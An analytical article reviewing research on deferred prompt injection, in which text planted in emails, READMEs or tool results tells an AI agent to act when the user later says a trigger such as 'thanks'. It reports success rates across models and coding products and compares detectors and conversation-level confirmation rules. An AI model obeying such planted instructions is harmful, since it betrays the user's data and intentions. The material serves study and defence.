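A deferred instruction is meant to take effect in the second turn, so a fair comparison must give immediate instructions a second turn too. They had one, but none led to the harmful call after the user's second message on any of the seven models. Having a second turn therefore doesn't explain the gap between deferred and immediate instructions.

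The same result is also evidence against the possibility that the user's second message alone led a model to use the tool. If it had, those calls would also have appeared in the trials with immediate instructions.

The last column excludes cases where the model didn't wait. Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, often carried out the deferred instruction immediately, and these cases made up more than half of its successes. Excluding them for every model lowers the average only slightly.

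Even the small gap on the Qwen models is unlikely to be chance. Each carried out 19 of 896 deferred instructions and none of the immediate ones. If the two wordings worked equally well, the probability that all 19 successes would have the same wording is

2 × (1/2)^19 ≈ 0.000004,

or about one in 260,000. This calculation treats the pairs as independent, which they aren't quite, because a generator assembled the texts from a limited stock of parts. All 19 successes on Qwen2.5-32B came from the Slack goal. The result is good evidence about these texts and weaker evidence about texts that a different attacker would write.

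### "Thanks" works best

Szczepaniak and colleagues sorted the triggers into three groups: closings such as "thanks" and "bye", verbs for agent tasks, and what they call meta references.

| Model | Meta references | Agent verbs | Closings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 2.3% | 19.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.0% | 20.6% | 40.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.3% | 13.5% | 31.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.1% | 15.6% | 24.9% |
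| GPT-4.1 | 1.5% | 5.3% | 24.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.0% | 1.1% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0% | 2.9% | 2.1% |

Closings have the highest rate on every model except Qwen2.5-72B, where the numbers are too small to matter. Llama-3.1-8B's 9.1% rate for meta references probably has little to do with the trigger, since that model acted in the first turn in about 10% of all its trials.

The overall success rates depend on the mix of triggers. I inferred from the two tables that closings made up roughly 43% of the pairs, agent verbs 42% and meta references 15%. An attacker can use only closings, which raises the average success rate across the seven models from 16.5% to 26.7%. The higher figure is more relevant to the attacks in the invitation study, which mostly waited for a courtesy word.

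The models may have obeyed more often because "thanks", unlike a verb such as "summarise", gives them no task, but the experiment did not test this. Users paying less attention as they sign off can't explain the result, because the tests used prepared messages.

The attacker's goal affected the success rate about as much as the trigger did. Attempts to let an outsider into Slack succeeded in 35% of deferred trials on average, and in 75% on Llama-3.1-70B. Attempts to intercept the user's email succeeded in 6% on average. This goal is close to the paper's running example, in which the user's "thanks" triggers the forwarding of their mail. Grok-4.20 intercepted email in 27% of trials, and no other model did so in more than about 6%.

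### Why a condition might succeed where a command fails

Szczepaniak and colleagues argue that a command is meant to override the user's request, while a conditional instruction about what to do later only adds to it. Developers train models to reject text meant to take over the task, so this training may not apply to conditional instructions.

The results fit this explanation, but the paper offers two others that fit them just as well. One is that training has included many hidden commands but few hidden conditions, in which case better training examples would close much of the gap. The other is that, by the second turn, the planted text is part of the conversation's history and the newest message comes from the user.

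The ranking of triggers is some evidence against the first explanation. If a condition worked by adding to the user's request, it should work best when the user has just requested an action, but the most effective trigger was "Thanks", a reply that contains no request.

The experiment can't settle the matter because the deferred text in each pair differs from the immediate one in its grammar, takes effect later, and contains words that match the user's second message. Testing a conditional instruction whose condition is already true when the model reads it would separate the effect of the grammar from that of the delay.

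### Newer models

Most of the seven models were old by September 2026. Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 date from 2024, and GPT-4.1 from April 2025. The team ran Grok-4.20 in its non-reasoning version. Nobody appears to have published a replication of the test on the 896 pairs. Replication would be hard because the team shares the pairs only with vetted researchers on request.

*Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the closest independent test. It used newer models and also matched each deferred attack with a direct one. A tool's output contained the planted instruction, and the trigger was a later task. For example, the instruction might tell the assistant to send the attacker the user's account balance the next time a request involved sending email. Li and colleagues used a stricter criterion than the paired experiment, checking details such as the attacker's address as well as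 the tool. The table gives their results when the instruction stayed in the same conversation, with 162 cases in each column.

| Model | Direct | Deferred |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.9% | 74.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.1% | 42.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.1% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 3.1% | 13.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 3.7% | 13.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 8.8% | 27.0% |

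On average, the deferred instructions again succeeded far more often, but they had little or no advantage on two of the strongest models. They succeeded only five more times in 162 cases on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the direct instructions did better on GPT-5.4. Li and colleagues didn't use closings such as "thanks" as triggers, so their figures may understate how well those would work.

They also tried instructions that lacked a detail the attacker needed, so the assistant had to ask the user for it. These almost never worked directly (0.5%), but worked in 25.7% of cases when the assistant could act in a later turn. The later-turn rate was 63% on Gemini 3 Flash and again zero on GPT-5.4. In one simulated run, a user asked for coffee shops. The assistant first asked for the names of a private code repository and a collaborator, gave the collaborator access to the repository, and then listed the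 coffee shops. Another model played the user and its role was to supply such details, so the figures don't show how many people would answer such an odd question.

Despite that zero, GPT-5.4 carried out about 35% of the instructions that had reached its memory or its stored skills (reusable notes on how to do a task) in the same study. Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, found that a small change in the trigger can also raise an attack's success rate from zero. Leong planted a rule in documents that an assistant could search, had the assistant save it to memory, and three sessions later asked for a status email. When asked only for a draft, GPT-5.4 never sent the attacker anything in 40 runs, but it hardly sent any email at all. When Leong supplied the text and asked the model to send it, GPT-5.4 emailed the attacker in all 20 runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from none in 40 to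 6 in 20, and GPT-5.6-sol from none in 40 to 5 in 20.

Leong's October 2026 runs covered 29 hosted models and model settings from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. When asked for a draft, 18 of them sent something to the attacker at least once in about ten runs. The assistant's first task was to find compliance rules and save them, which made the attack easier, and the runs did not include an immediate instruction for comparison. The results show that models released in 2026 still act on planted rules long afterwards, but they don't show whether the delay made this more likely.

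### Are better-aligned models more exposed?

Szczepaniak and colleagues write that deferred instructions work on the models that most reliably refuse immediate ones, and they describe this as a property of more capable, better-aligned models. Grok-4.20 fits this description, with no successful immediate attacks and the highest number of successful deferred ones.

The Qwen models don't fit this explanation. Like Grok-4.20, they refused every immediate instruction, which makes them equally well aligned by the paper's measure, but they carried out only 2.1% of the deferred ones. They often identified the planted text as phishing. Size doesn't explain the difference either, since Qwen2.5-72B is slightly larger than Llama-3.1-70B.

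The averages don't support the claim either. Five models obeyed at most 0.1% of immediate instructions, and their deferred success rates average

(34.2 + 26.1 + 13.1 + 2.1 + 2.1) / 5 = 15.5%.

The other two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama-3.1-8B, average 19.0%. Models that resisted commands were therefore no more exposed to deferred instructions than models that didn't. The increase from immediate to deferred instructions was larger for the resistant models, but their rates started near zero and had little room to fall.

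Li and colleagues' data show the opposite relationship. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 3 Flash were the easiest models to attack directly, and deferred attacks on them succeeded 55.9% of the time on average, compared with 15.5% for the other five models. Szczepaniak and colleagues' own test of a Llama model is consistent with this, since extra training against injection cut the success rate of deferred attacks from 27.5% to 11.8%.

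Refusing immediate instructions is poor evidence that a model will refuse deferred ones. Among the five models that refused almost every immediate instruction, the success rate of deferred instructions ranged from 2% to 34%, and nobody could have predicted each model's rate from the usual test.

### Trials on nine products

A commercial product adds its own instructions and filters to the model, so a model's AgentDojo result may not hold for the product. The team therefore attacked eight coding agents and Google Assistant in August 2026, using 30 deferred and 30 immediate instructions on each.

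For the coding agents, the researchers put the planted text in a code repository's README, the file that introduces a project to its users. The user asked the agent to download the repository and read its files, then sent a harmless message containing the trigger. The attack succeeded if data that the researchers had planted reached their server.

| Product | Model | Immediate | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
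| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3% | 83% |
| GitHub Copilot | MAI Code-1-Flash, low setting | 0% | 70% |
| Devin CLI | SWE 1.6 Slow | 0% | 57% |
| Amazon Kiro CLI | Qwen3-Coder-Next | 0% | 57% |
| Cursor CLI | Composer 2.5 Fast | 0% | 53% |
| Qwen Code | Qwen3-Coder-Next | 0% | 53% |
| Claude Code | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 50% |
| Google Assistant | Not named | 0% | 50% |
| OpenAI Codex | GPT-5.4 mini, low reasoning | 0% | 43% |

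In total, the percentages correspond to about 155 successes in 270 deferred trials and one success in 270 immediate trials. That difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

The individual rates are much less certain. With 30 trials, the 95% interval for Codex is 27% to 61%, and the same method gives about 66% to 93% for Gemini CLI. Most of the products could have the same true rate. Each of the 30 attacks also used a different text, so a 50% rate means that half of the texts worked. It doesn't measure how often any one text would work if repeated.

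Many of the models were small or fast versions, which cost less and usually resist injection less well. Someone using Claude Code or Codex with a stronger model might be safer, but these trials don't show by how much. Two products ran the same model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, and had nearly the same rates, 53% and 57%. Both are far above Qwen2.5's 2.1%, so the resistance of the older Qwen models doesn't predict that of the newer one.

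Surprisingly, the products did worse than the bare models. Data theft succeeded in at most 22% of deferred trials in AgentDojo, but in 43% to 83% of trials on the coding agents. Part of the reason may be that READMEs often contain instructions for developers on what to do and when, so an agent has better reason to treat conditions as legitimate in a README than in a hotel review. The comparison isn't exact, because the models, tools and texts also differed.

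The immediate instructions came from a single simple baseline, and the paper acknowledges that a stronger one could narrow the gap. Attackers adapt commands to the product they target, and Rehberger's attacks on ChatGPT and Copilot show that a well-adapted immediate instruction can succeed. The 0% to 3% success rate for plain commands is therefore not an upper limit for immediate attacks.

All the sessions lasted two turns. In a longer conversation, the product might discard the planted text or leave it out of a summary. The closest evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who planted false facts instead of instructions and delayed the request that used them. As they extended the conversation to 20 turns, the success rate fell from 62.7% to 40.7%. If instructions lose their effect at a similar rate, a long conversation offers only limited protection.

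The paper appeared before the team had finished notifying the companies, so they published no working attack on any named product. Some companies had not yet had a chance to confirm or dispute the results.

### Google Assistant, a year after the fixes

The 50% figure for Google Assistant seems at odds with Google's 2025 statements that it had mitigated the attacks reported to it. The outcomes listed for Google Assistant are controlling devices, locating the user, deleting calendar events and streaming video, all of which had appeared in the invitation study.

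Both can be true if the wording was new. Google had tested its defences on the researchers' prompts and variations of them, and a classifier trained that way could stop the old prompts but miss 15 out of 30 new ones. Gavish says the threat keeps evolving, so Google wasn't promising to stop every future version. If the team instead reused its 2025 prompts, Google's fix had either never fully covered Google Assistant or had stopped working. Outsiders can't tell whether the wording was new without seeing the prompts.

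The planted text may also have arrived by a route that Google didn't screen, as WhatsApp messages perhaps did in SafeBreach's attack. Google had also promised to ask users for confirmation before controlling devices, so a trial in which the tester gave that confirmation would mean something different from one in which a window opened without a request.

The paper's description of the trials fits only the coding agents. A voice assistant that streams video or deletes an event has not downloaded a repository or sent planted data to a server, so the test of Google Assistant must have used another method and another definition of success. The attack succeeded in 15 of 30 trials, which gives a confidence interval of about 33% to 67%. The result is good evidence that deferred instructions still worked on Google Assistant in August 2026, but poor evidence of how often they would work against an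 ordinary user.

### Ordinary phrases were not new

Szczepaniak and colleagues distinguish their work from Rehberger's by writing that delayed tool invocation "hard-codes a single tool-invocation trigger", whereas an explosive prompt waits for a harmless phrase from the user. This distinction is wrong, because Rehberger's attack on Gemini's memory also waited for the user to say "yes", "sure" or "no", and the attack in the invitation study, which Nassi co-wrote, waited for "thanks".

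Those attacks also didn't need a stored memory to carry the instruction from one turn to the next. Rehberger's "yes" created a memory entry, but until then the instruction was only text in the conversation, as it is in an explosive prompt. The 2026 paper uses the same technique but adds a comparison with a matched command, which none of the earlier demonstrations had.

### Have criminals used it?

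The paper also describes the attack as "already demonstrated in the wild", which in security usually means that real attackers have used it against real victims. But the works it cites are disclosures by researchers who attacked commercial products using their own accounts. MITRE more accurately grades the technique as "Demonstrated" rather than "Realized".

Criminals use indirect prompt injection. Mascellino's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (2026) reports on a campaign that the security company Barracuda analysed in October. The emails carried a password-protected attachment for the human reader and hidden instructions for the assistant that summarises the inbox. Barracuda also described an invoice email whose hidden text told the assistant to add a false priority task about changing a supplier's payment details. None of the article's examples waits for the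 user's reply, and Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

Similar evidence comes from websites. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that Zscaler, another security company, found sites in July with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, reported its first sighting of hidden text intended to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer. Khodayari (2026) concluded in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that text meant to interfere with language models is already found across the web.

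Google carried out the broadest search. It looked at static sites, such as blogs and forums, in a repository that collects 2 to 3 billion pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Most of what it first found was harmless because, Google noted, research papers and security articles quote many injections. A few of the real ones tried to steal data, but Google saw no significant number of advanced attacks, such as ones using the data-stealing prompts that researchers had published in 2025. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's conclusion that attackers had not yet used that research at scale.

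None of these findings documents a criminal using a deferred instruction, but such an attack would be easy to miss. Google searched public pages, and the attacks on Gemini arrived by email, invitation or private message, which only the victim and the mail provider can see. The victim may not notice either, because the harmful action follows their own "thanks" and the message that caused it could be several screens back.

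Criminals may also have little need to delay their instructions. In Barracuda's invoice example, the assistant only has to write a misleading summary, and an employee then sends the money. Delay is worthwhile when the attacker wants the assistant itself to act and the product blocks it from acting immediately. As more people let assistants send money and messages for them, more attackers will be in that position.

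## 2026: detecting deferred instructions before the model reads them

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in the text it retrieves. Meta has released a model trained this way, and Szczepaniak and colleagues attacked it with matched pairs of immediate and deferred instructions. The model ignored every immediate instruction but carried out 11.8% of the deferred ones, always after the user had sent the trigger.

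### Why the training failed in the second turn

The model, Meta-SecAlign (SecAlign for short), comes from *Meta-SecAlign* by Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025). Each training example combines a user's request, data labelled as untrusted, and an instruction planted in that data. In one example, the user asks for a recipe for a given dish, and the data contains the word "omelette" followed by a question about the origins of yoga. The training makes the model more likely to give the recipe and less likely to discuss yoga.

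Szczepaniak and colleagues compared SecAlign with the ordinary Llama model that Meta had started from, using 2,002 pairs of planted texts in AgentDojo.

| Model | Immediate | Deferred, first turn | Deferred, trigger turn | Deferred, either turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, no defence | 18.7% | 12.0% | 17.1% | 27.5% |
| SecAlign | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.8% | 11.8% |

SecAlign prevented all the attacks in the first turn but fewer than a third in the trigger turn. Szczepaniak and colleagues explain that by then the planted text is in the conversation history and the newest message comes from the user, whose instructions SecAlign is trained to follow.

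The planted text may still have carried its untrusted label in that history. But SecAlign's training examples end with the first answer, so they include no later user message that seems to meet a condition in earlier data.

Adding the missing examples to SecAlign's training reduced the share of deferred instructions it carried out by only about two percentage points. The team trained it further on 1,200 two-turn examples that rewarded it for not acting after the trigger. They left out "thanks", "bye", "ok" and "sure" to test whether the training would carry over to new triggers. The best version still carried out 9.6% of deferred instructions, and longer training raised the figure to 10.4%. This suggests that missing examples were not the whole problem, though more or better examples might help more.

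Some defences outside the model also rely on an attack acting at once. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) describes a check that shows retrieved text to a language model and treats the text as safe if the model doesn't call a tool. A deferred instruction tells the model to do nothing yet, so it should pass this check whenever the model follows it correctly.

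Yu and colleagues tested only immediate attacks. Their second module extracts only the data the assistant needs, such as a date or an email address. Extraction could also remove a deferred instruction, but it helps less when the user wants a summary of the whole email.

### Three released detectors

A detector, like Google's content classifiers, examines retrieved text before the assistant's model reads it, so it has to catch a deferred instruction in the first turn. Szczepaniak and colleagues tested three detectors that anyone can download.

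Prompt Guard 2 is a small language model that labels text as benign or malicious. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card*, text counts as malicious only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. Meta dropped a category for text that might cause a model to follow instructions unintentionally, because it was too broad to be useful. A sentence asking the assistant to forward some mail once the user says thanks doesn't explicitly override anything, so Prompt Guard 2 could let it through and still be working as Meta intended.

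PIGuard is also a small language model that classifies text. Li and Liu (2024) describe an earlier version in *InjecGuard*, which they trained on about 61,000 harmless texts and 16,000 injections. They were especially concerned about detectors that flag harmless sentences for containing words such as "ignore". To find such words, they ran each entry in their detector's vocabulary through it separately. They then expanded the training data with 1,000 harmless sentences containing the words it had wrongly flagged.

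*PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) runs the text through a language model and takes the model's internal activations at the last token. A linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of them, then estimates whether the text contains an instruction of any kind. Some of the paper's own tests used conditional instructions, which told the model to give a wrong answer when asked a particular question. PIShield missed at most 2% of these, so a condition doesn't by itself hide an instruction from this method.

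Szczepaniak and colleagues first ran the detectors on a fixed set of 3,998 harmless documents and 1,870 that contained a deferred instruction. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless documents. Then they tested the detectors on the results that tools returned to an assistant in AgentDojo, again aiming for a 1% false-positive rate.

| Detector | Deferred instructions caught in documents | Planted texts caught in tool results | Deferred attack success remaining |
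|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 34.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 52.7% | 17.6% | 22.7% |
| PIGuard | 40.5% | 1.2% | 31.7% |
| PIShield | 13.4% | 56.6% | 9.7% |

For the last column, the team recorded the undefended assistant's runs and applied each detector to the recordings. They counted an attack as blocked if the detector flagged any tool result in the run. This is a fair way to count attacks, but it doesn't measure how much useful work the assistant could still do. The 34.3% is higher than the 27.5% in the SecAlign comparison because it excludes runs in which the text grew too long for the model. The team couldn't exclude such runs for SecAlign, but they estimate that doing so would raise its 11.8% by two or three points.

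On Meta's own test of jailbreaks (attempts to get past a model's safety rules), Prompt Guard 2 caught 97.5% of attacks at the same false-positive rate. The deferred instructions were a different kind of text, and it caught only 16.5% of them at its default threshold because their scores were often too low. It still scored a randomly chosen deferred instruction higher than a randomly chosen harmless document about 95% of the time.

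### Are deferred instructions harder to detect?

Szczepaniak and colleagues' results for the released detectors contradict their claim that the deferred form gets past defences at least as often as the immediate form at every layer they measured. At its default threshold, PIGuard caught 47.1% of deferred instructions and 24.0% of immediate ones. PIShield caught 77.9% of each. Prompt Guard 2 caught 16.5% of deferred instructions and, judging from its totals, about 11% of immediate ones.

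These detectors were therefore poor at finding both kinds of instruction, and conditional wording, if anything, made an instruction easier to find. But missing a deferred instruction is more dangerous, because the models in the paired experiment carried out far more of those.

### Why the two rankings disagree

PIShield caught the fewest deferred instructions in the documents but prevented the most attacks on the assistant, probably mostly because the two tests used different harmless texts. Half of the collections of harmless documents contained chat examples, which are full of legitimate instructions. PIShield looks for instructions of any kind, and at its default threshold it wrongly flagged 97.6% of the harmless documents from one such collection but none from Wikipedia. To lower the overall false-positive rate to 1%, the team had to set the threshold so high that PIShield missed most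 of the attacks.

A list of bank transactions or hotel bookings contains few instructions, so on the assistant's tool results PIShield could use a threshold that caught many more attacks without exceeding the limit on false positives.

PIGuard, by contrast, did reasonably well on the documents but caught almost nothing in the tool results, which were typically twice as long and in JSON, a structured data format. Li and Liu had generated extra training examples in 17 formats, including JSON and email, but these made up only 435 of the more than 76,000 training texts.

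The number of planted texts a detector catches doesn't show how many attacks it stops, because many of those texts would have failed anyway. A developer choosing a detector needs to test it on the kind of text the assistant will read and count the harmful actions that still happen.

### Retraining on deferred examples

The team then trained the detectors on about 32,000 texts, half of them harmless and the rest split equally between immediate and deferred instructions. At a 1% false-positive rate, Prompt Guard 2 now caught 87.8% of the deferred instructions in documents, and PIGuard caught 89.5%. The attack success rate against the assistant fell to 7.5% with Prompt Guard 2 and 8.1% with PIGuard.

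Retrained PIShield did even better on the documents, catching 99.2%, but 29.2% of the attacks on the assistant still succeeded. This result is weak evidence about the method, because the team retrained PIShield on texts cut off at 256 tokens and then applied it to texts of up to 4,096. The activations at the last token were therefore unlike those it was trained on.

The improvement in Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard shows that the released versions lacked suitable training examples. It is less clear how they would perform against a real attacker, because the same generator produced both the training and the test attacks. The team removed test texts whose harmful request also appeared in the training data, but the two sets still shared sentence patterns, condition words and triggers.

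Retraining also made both detectors flag harmless Wikipedia texts, which neither had done before. At the default threshold, the fully retrained Prompt Guard 2 flagged 47% of them and PIGuard flagged 39%. Prompt Guard 2's false positive rate on the other collections stayed at or below 3%. A developer who compared only overall scores would have missed this problem and chosen a version that flagged nearly half of the Wikipedia texts.

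The retrained detectors and the further-trained SecAlign have different weaknesses:

| Defence after retraining | Immediate attacks that succeeded | Deferred attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| SecAlign | 0.0% | 9.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 12.9% | 7.5% |
| PIGuard | 8.0% | 8.1% |

Szczepaniak and colleagues therefore recommend using a detector together with a trained model. They didn't test the combination, so the following estimate is rough. Retrained Prompt Guard 2 let through 22% of successful deferred attacks (7.5 of every 34.3). If it let through the same share of the attacks that succeed against the released SecAlign, about 2.6% of attacks would still succeed (0.22 × 11.8%). The true figure would be higher if attacks that evade the detector are also more likely to work against the model.

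### How DeFuse works

The team also built their own detector, DeFuse, which looks for the wording of a deferred instruction. It works in five steps:

1. It divides the text into overlapping windows of 15 words, each starting five words after the previous one. A 100-word email has 18 windows.
2. It uses FastText, a method for representing words as lists of numbers, to turn each window into a list of 384 numbers.
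3. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.
4. It takes the highest window score as the score for the whole text.
5. It flags the text if that score reaches the threshold, before the text enters the assistant's context.

If the windows score s₁ to s_N and the threshold is τ, DeFuse flags the text when

max(s₁, …, s_N) ≥ τ.

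The windows prevent an attacker from hiding a sentence in a long email, where the other words would dilute the signal. The planted sentences are typically about 20 words long, and any sentence of at least 19 words contains one complete window. In tests on 100-word texts, placing the sentence at the beginning, middle or end made almost no difference.

The team trained the classifier on 7,844 texts, half of them emails from the public archive of the energy company Enron. The other half were deferred instructions with no surrounding text, so that the classifier couldn't learn to associate attacks with the subject of an email. DeFuse takes about 1.2 milliseconds per document on a laptop, compared with 31 for Prompt Guard 2.

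The detector's success on the assistant's tool results depends heavily on the threshold. At a 5% false-positive rate, only 3.0% of deferred attacks succeeded. The team had aimed for a 1% rate, as with the other detectors, but 4.5% of the harmless tool results scored 0.9999 or higher. Any threshold low enough to include that cluster would exceed the target, so the threshold was set above it, where the detector flags almost nothing. This gave a false-positive rate of 0.10%, and 25.8% of attacks succeeded, not much better than with no defence.

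The 3.0% is lower than the 7.5% for retrained Prompt Guard 2, but DeFuse was allowed five times as many false positives. The team doesn't give Prompt Guard 2's result at 5%, so the comparison doesn't show which detector is better at the same cost. That cost can be considerable. If an assistant reads 20 harmless tool results, and each has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the probability of at least one is

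1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

### Long documents cause false alarms

Taking the highest score creates a problem with long texts, because every additional window is another chance for a false alarm. Let p be the probability that DeFuse wrongly flags a single harmless window. If the windows are independent, the probability that it wrongly flags a harmless document with N windows is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Szczepaniak and colleagues give the example of a 2,000-word document with 402 windows. An error rate of 1% per window sounds low, but it gives

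1 − 0.99⁴⁰² = 98%,

so DeFuse would flag nearly every harmless document of that length. To keep the rate for the whole document at 5%, the error rate per window would have to be

1 − 0.95^(1/402) ≈ 0.013%,

or about one window in 7,800.

Neighbouring windows share ten of their 15 words, so they aren't independent, but the formula still fits the team's measurements well. At DeFuse's default threshold of 0.5, an error rate of about 2% per window reproduces most of the false-positive rates they found. The table uses slightly fewer windows than the example above because four of the example's 402 windows come from a planted sentence.

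| Words | Windows in a harmless document | Predicted false positives at 2% per window | Measured false positives | Rate per window needed for 5% overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 4% | 6.4% | 2.5% |
| 100 | 18 | 30% | 30.6% | 0.28% |
| 500 | 98 | 86% | 85.6% | 0.052% |
| 2,000 | 398 | Over 99.9% | 100% | 0.013% |

A threshold that suits emails can be useless for reports. When the team set one for a 5% false-positive rate on Enron emails, DeFuse wrongly flagged 46.0% of full-length Wikipedia articles and 83.9% of full-length government reports, which were typically about 6,700 words long. When the team cut every text to 100 words, the rate was between 3.6% and 8.5% on all the collections, so length mattered much more than subject.

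The obvious remedy is a stricter threshold for longer documents. In the team's tests, a threshold high enough to avoid flagging any of 500 harmless 2,000-word texts still caught 96.8% of the attacks. But the developer has to set these thresholds using texts like those the assistant will read.

Other detectors can have the same problem. Prompt Guard 2 reads at most 512 tokens at a time, and Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* page recommends splitting longer texts and scanning each part. If each part has a 1% false-positive rate, the formula gives a rate of about 10% for a ten-part document.

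### Ordinary mail is full of conditions

A detector that looks for conditional wording has to distinguish attacks from legitimate conditions, such as a travel agent's offer to book once the user agrees. Fifteen words may not be enough to show whether a sentence addresses the user or the assistant. READMEs are even harder because they normally contain conditional instructions.

The harmless emails in the DeFuse tests must have included some conditional sentences, and the false-positive rates reflect them. However, Szczepaniak and colleagues don't report a separate rate for harmless texts that combine a condition, a likely trigger and a request. Li and Liu showed why this matters by writing 339 harmless sentences containing words common in attacks. Existing open detectors classified fewer than 60% of them correctly, when guessing would have scored 50%. A similar collection of harmless conditional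 sentences would be a much harder test for DeFuse than ordinary mail.

False alarms also matter more when attacks are rare. If one email in 10,000 contains a deferred instruction, a detector with a 5% false-positive rate would flag about 500 harmless emails for every attack it could catch. Withholding all of them, or asking the user about each, would soon annoy users.

### Attackers can rephrase

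DeFuse recognises the wording of a condition, which an attacker can change. To test it on unfamiliar texts, the team divided the generator's sentence patterns, openings, condition words, triggers and harmful requests into two groups. They trained DeFuse on texts built from one group and tested it on texts built from the other, repeating this with ten different divisions. It caught 88.0% of the new texts on average, at a false-positive rate of 4.7%.

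This is good evidence that DeFuse doesn't depend on exact phrases it has seen. But the new texts pursued the same kinds of goal, and the team chose their parts without trying to fool the detector. A real attacker would look for wordings that it misses. If 12% of wordings get through, someone who can test them against a copy of the detector would need about eight attempts on average to find one, though that wording would still have to work on the assistant's model. Szczepaniak and colleagues didn't test an attacker who rephrases the condition to avoid detection, and they name this as the main direction for improving DeFuse.

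Research on other detectors suggests that such an attacker would do considerably better than the fixed tests imply. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), average attack success across several defences on one small model was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones, which change in response to the defence. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) reports that an adaptive attack cut the share of injections caught by a detector similar to PIShield from 100% to 48%, and recommends using such detectors as an additional signal, not as a defence on their own.

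*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) found the same weakness in jailbreak detectors, along with many false alarms on harmless prompts that resembled attacks. But PIShield missed at most 2% of injections when Zou and colleagues attacked it adaptively, so the damage varies between detectors and attacks. None of these studies tested instructions that wait for a later turn.

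*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) concludes from earlier adaptive attacks that a better score on a fixed test usually doesn't make a detector measurably harder to evade. The defences that hold up tend to rely on something an attacker can't easily change, such as where text came from. For example, an attacker can reword a condition with almost no effort, but the sentence still arrives in an email from a stranger.

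## Defences that follow untrusted text across turns

A stranger's email remains untrusted however many messages the user sends after it, and software can keep track of that. The simplest way, which Rehberger recommended on Embrace The Red, is to require confirmation for every sensitive tool call once untrusted data has entered the conversation.

### A rule for the whole conversation

Let u(k) be 1 if the assistant has read untrusted content in turn k, and 0 if it has not. For the current turn t, only what the assistant has read so far counts. Rehberger's recommendation for a sensitive tool call c then becomes:

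run c without asking if and only if u(1) = u(2) = … = u(t) = 0; otherwise ask the user

The one-turn rule used only u(t), which reset to 0 with every user message. Under the new rule, a 1 from an earlier turn still counts. The table applies both rules to an email with a hidden instruction for the assistant to open a window when the user says "thanks".

| Moment | u(1) | u(2) | Sensitive call | One-turn rule | Whole-conversation rule |
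|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 1, before the email arrives | 0 | – | Fetch the email | Allow | Allow |
| Turn 1, after the email arrives | 1 | – | Open the window | Refuse | Ask |
| Turn 2, after "thanks" | 1 | 0 | Open the window | Allow | Ask |

In the last row, a user who only meant to be polite gets a request to open a window and can decline. The rule works regardless of how the instruction is worded or how many turns it waits. It also works if the application has deleted the email and kept only the assistant's summary, because the flag is attached to the conversation rather than to the text.

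The flag disappears when the conversation ends, but a saved memory doesn't. Rehberger therefore also recommended asking the user before saving any memory.

### Counting the prompts

The rule also interrupts honest users. If someone has one email summarised and then makes ten ordinary requests, the number of interruptions depends on whether "sensitive" actions include reading private data or only changing and sending things.

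| Request | Tool call | Prompt if reading counts | Prompt if only changes count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the summary into a list | None | No | No |
| Find the budget document | Search Drive | Yes | No |
| Add up its figures | None | No | No |
| Show Thursday's meetings | Read the calendar | Yes | No |
| Move the 3 pm meeting to 4 pm | Change an event | Yes | Yes |
| Check tomorrow's weather | Public lookup | No | No |
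| Draft a reply to the email | None | No | No |
| Send it | Send an email | Yes | Yes |
| Turn the heating on | Control a device | Yes | Yes |
| Remember that I prefer afternoon meetings | Save a memory | Yes | Yes |
| **Total** | | **6** | **4** |

The one-turn rule would have let all six of these calls through, so the new rule adds six confirmation prompts under the broader definition or four under the narrower one, all for actions the user wanted. The narrower definition is less annoying, but it would have missed Rehberger's first demonstration, in which Gemini only searched Drive.

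An assistant connected to a mailbox will probably read something from a stranger in most sessions, so the narrower rule is nearly the same as confirming every change, whatever the user has read.

### Labels on pieces of data

Provenance tracking can reduce the interruptions by recording which pieces of text are untrusted, instead of treating the whole conversation as suspect. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a Microsoft system of this kind called FIDES. Each piece of data has an integrity label, trusted (T) or untrusted (U). Data made from several pieces takes the least trusted label among them:

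T ⊔ T = T

T ⊔ U = U

U ⊔ U = U

A separate label records who may read the data, so the software can stop an agent from sending a confidential document to an outsider.

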